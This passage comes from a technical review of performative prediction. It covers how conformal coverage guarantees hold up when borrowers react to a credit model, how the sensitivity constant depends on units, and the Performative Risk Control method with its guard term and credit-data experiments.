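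They also give an algorithm that roughly matches this rate when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and β/γ is close to 1. It retrains until the starting predictor hardly matters, deploys the average of the predictors from the later rounds, and then calibrates on fresh data. A second algorithm works for a finite set of predictors and does not need these conditions on the loss, but its guarantee is weaker. The amount of data it needs grows like 1/(1−L)³, which is a factor of 8 at L = 0.5 and 1,000 at L = 0.9.

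### What the experiments measure

The credit study uses "Give Me Some Credit", a public data set of loan applicants, and simulates borrowers who change their features in response to the model. When ordinary conformal prediction is calibrated on data from before any manipulation, its coverage falls well below the 90% target as the manipulation gets stronger. The averaging algorithm's coverage stays close to the target, but its intervals are much wider when the manipulation is strong.

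The paper presents these results as curves without stating coverage figures, and it doesn't specify how the simulated borrowers respond. The comparison also can't separate the effect of retraining the predictor from that of calibrating on fresh data, because the algorithm does both. A bank that kept its first predictor and calibrated on the borrowers it attracted would also have 90% coverage. The study is good evidence that calibrating on old data can fail, but not that the bank has to approach an equilibrium.

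The controlled experiments use outcomes drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 + Lθ and standard deviation 1. The score is |y − θ|, the target is again 90%, and there are 2,000 repetitions per setting. For L between 0 and 0.7, the sample size needed to bring the excess miscoverage below 2 percentage points was roughly

107/(1−L)² + 97.

This gives 204 samples at L = 0, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,286 at L = 0.7. The increases over L = 0 are 2.6-fold and 6.3-fold, smaller than the 4-fold and 11-fold that the leading term alone would give.

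Most of the measured shortfall in coverage is probably ordinary calibration noise rather than the result of missing the equilibrium. The score treats positive and negative errors alike, so being a small distance ε from the equilibrium lowers coverage by only about 0.17ε². With 1,286 samples and L = 0.7, a rough calculation gives ε = 0.13 and a loss of 0.3 percentage points. As L grows, the algorithm spreads its data over more rounds, which leaves fewer samples for the final calibration. The experiment therefore supports the predicted growth in the data this algorithm needs, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism in the lower bound.

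Another experiment placed the predictor at a chosen distance ε from the equilibrium. For Lε up to 0.3, coverage stayed above the guaranteed 1 − α − Lε.

They also simulated the hard pair at L = 1 with e = 0.5/n. The procedure failed, either by missing the coverage target or by returning both outcomes, in every run with 100 samples, about 74% of runs with 500, about 89% with 1,000, and every run with 5,000 or more. At the large sample sizes, more than 99.7% of its answers contained both outcomes. Returning both outcomes can be right for the predictor in use. If retraining has left θ near ½, about half the borrowers default, so neither outcome alone has 90% coverage.

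### The unit that makes L equal to 1

L measures how much the data change per unit of distance between predictors, so its value depends on the unit. Suppose the bank with L = 1.25 reports its scores on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. The density B falls by a factor of 100 and L drops to 0.0125, although no borrower behaves differently.

The impossibility threshold moves in the same way. The proof measures the distance between two predictors as |θ − θ′|, the difference between two probabilities. With 2|θ − θ′| instead, the hard pair has L = 0.5 and the argument still works, so the impossibility begins at 0.5. The value 1 has a natural meaning only in the original unit, where L is the slope of the actual default rate against the predicted rate.

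The unit also matters for the positive result. Mahrous and Di Pietro say that L < 1 is sufficient for finite sets of predictors. The following counterexample is not in their paper. A bank can predict a default probability θ of 0, ½ or 1, and the true probability is 1 − θ because warnings make borrowers careful. The prediction ½ is stable. But if the bank starts at 0, everyone defaults, and retraining moves the prediction to 1. Then nobody defaults, and retraining moves it back to 0.

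This environment has L = 1 under the distance |θ − θ′|. If the distance is instead defined as 2|θ − θ′|, then L = 0.5 and the theorem's other assumptions also hold, but retraining still never reaches ½. The theorem allows any score, including one for which the final prediction set contains a single outcome and covers only half the borrowers at equilibrium. The gap in the proof is an unproved claim that predictors far from the equilibrium improve by at least a constant amount in each round. A correct version would have to relate the distance between predictors to the loss.

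If β measures only how the gradient changes with the data, a change of unit doesn't affect the condition ρ < 1, because the changes in L, β and γ cancel. But the theorem for the averaging algorithm defines L by total variation, while the convergence result it takes from Perdomo and colleagues uses the Wasserstein distance. The two distances give different sensitivities in the normal-distribution experiments, where a slope of 1.25 gives a total-variation sensitivity of only about 0.5, yet retraining diverges.

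The distance can also be measured between predictors' predictions instead of their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a network's prediction function, so two networks with different parameters but identical predictions produce the same data.

The planners' requirement that the closed-loop gain κ be below 1/3 neither implies L < 1 nor follows from it. κ is a dimensionless comparison of the required radius with the radius in use. Suppose widening the radius by 1 metre moves every pedestrian's path by half a metre, and the paths are otherwise identical. Then κ can be 0.5, but even a tiny change of radius gives a total variation distance of 1, so no finite L exists. Conversely, a small change in total variation can make a quantile jump if few scores lie near it.

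A planner also doesn't need an equilibrium to have coverage, since any radius r ≥ T(r) is valid, whether or not recalibration converges.

### Relaxing a rule from the safe side

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model fixed and adjusts only how cautiously the bank uses it. The rule's strictness, s, ranges from 0 to 1. At s = 1 the bank approves nobody automatically, so automatic approvals cause no losses. The method starts there and relaxes the rule step by step.

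In each round, the bank collects n cases under the current strictness s and considers every lower value s′. For each, it adds up three terms:

1. the average loss that the rule s′ would have had on the cases just collected;
2. an allowance c for sampling error;
3. a guard τ(s − s′) for the change in the borrowers' behaviour.

It then moves to the lowest s′ for which the sum is at most the permitted loss α. It stops when a round makes too little progress.

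The guard works if τ is at least G, a bound on how much the change in borrowers can raise the expected loss per unit of strictness. With high probability, the expected loss of the new rule is at most

(α − τ(s − s′)) + G(s − s′) ≤ α.

The first bracket bounds the loss of the new rule on the old population, and the second term covers the population's reaction. This is the same idea as the planner's margin for the next policy change. The guarantee holds for all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, and also ensures that the final loss is no more than a chosen tolerance below α. G doesn't have to be below 1, but a large G makes the steps smaller. If the bank has too little data for the tolerance it wants, the method keeps the safest rule.

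Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that limiting an expected loss doesn't generally guarantee coverage, but it does if the loss is 1 when the outcome lies outside the prediction set and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues mention this loss as an example, but their theorem requires a loss that changes continuously with s, so the bank would have to smooth it slightly. The coverage guarantee then applies to the population that each rule produces and doesn't depend on the equilibrium of retraining.

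Li and colleagues tested the method on the same credit data, with equal numbers of applicants who did and didn't default. The loss counts defaulters whom the bank approves automatically, as a share of all applicants. Simulated applicants could lower their predicted default probability by 0.3 and did so whenever that was enough for approval. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 trajectories for a guard of 1, with 2,000 cases per round, a limit of 0.3 and δ = 0.1, and also tried other guard values. The sensitivity G was at most 1.38. The method kept the final loss within its guarantee whenever the guard was large enough, and also at some smaller values, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

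A limit of 0.3 is very loose here. Half of the applicants default, so the bank can automatically approve up to 60% of the defaulters without exceeding it. The simulated applicants change only how they look to the model, not whether they default, so the experiment is a fair test of the procedure but leaves out the self-fulfilling defaults that Perdomo and colleagues began with.

A second version limits the average of the worst 10% of losses. Since this average depends on a tenth of the cases, the guard has to be ten times as large as G. With G at most 0.205, the theorem requires a guard of at least 2.05. The simulations used 10,000 cases per round because only 6.4% of applicants defaulted.

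In both versions, the bank has to know G before it relaxes the rule. Li and colleagues suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the problem. For their simulated applicants, they bound G by the share of defaulters times the maximum density of the defaulters' predicted probabilities. As with L = λB, the guard depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. A bank can count them in its records, but it can't tell from those records how far applicants will go to cross the cut-off.
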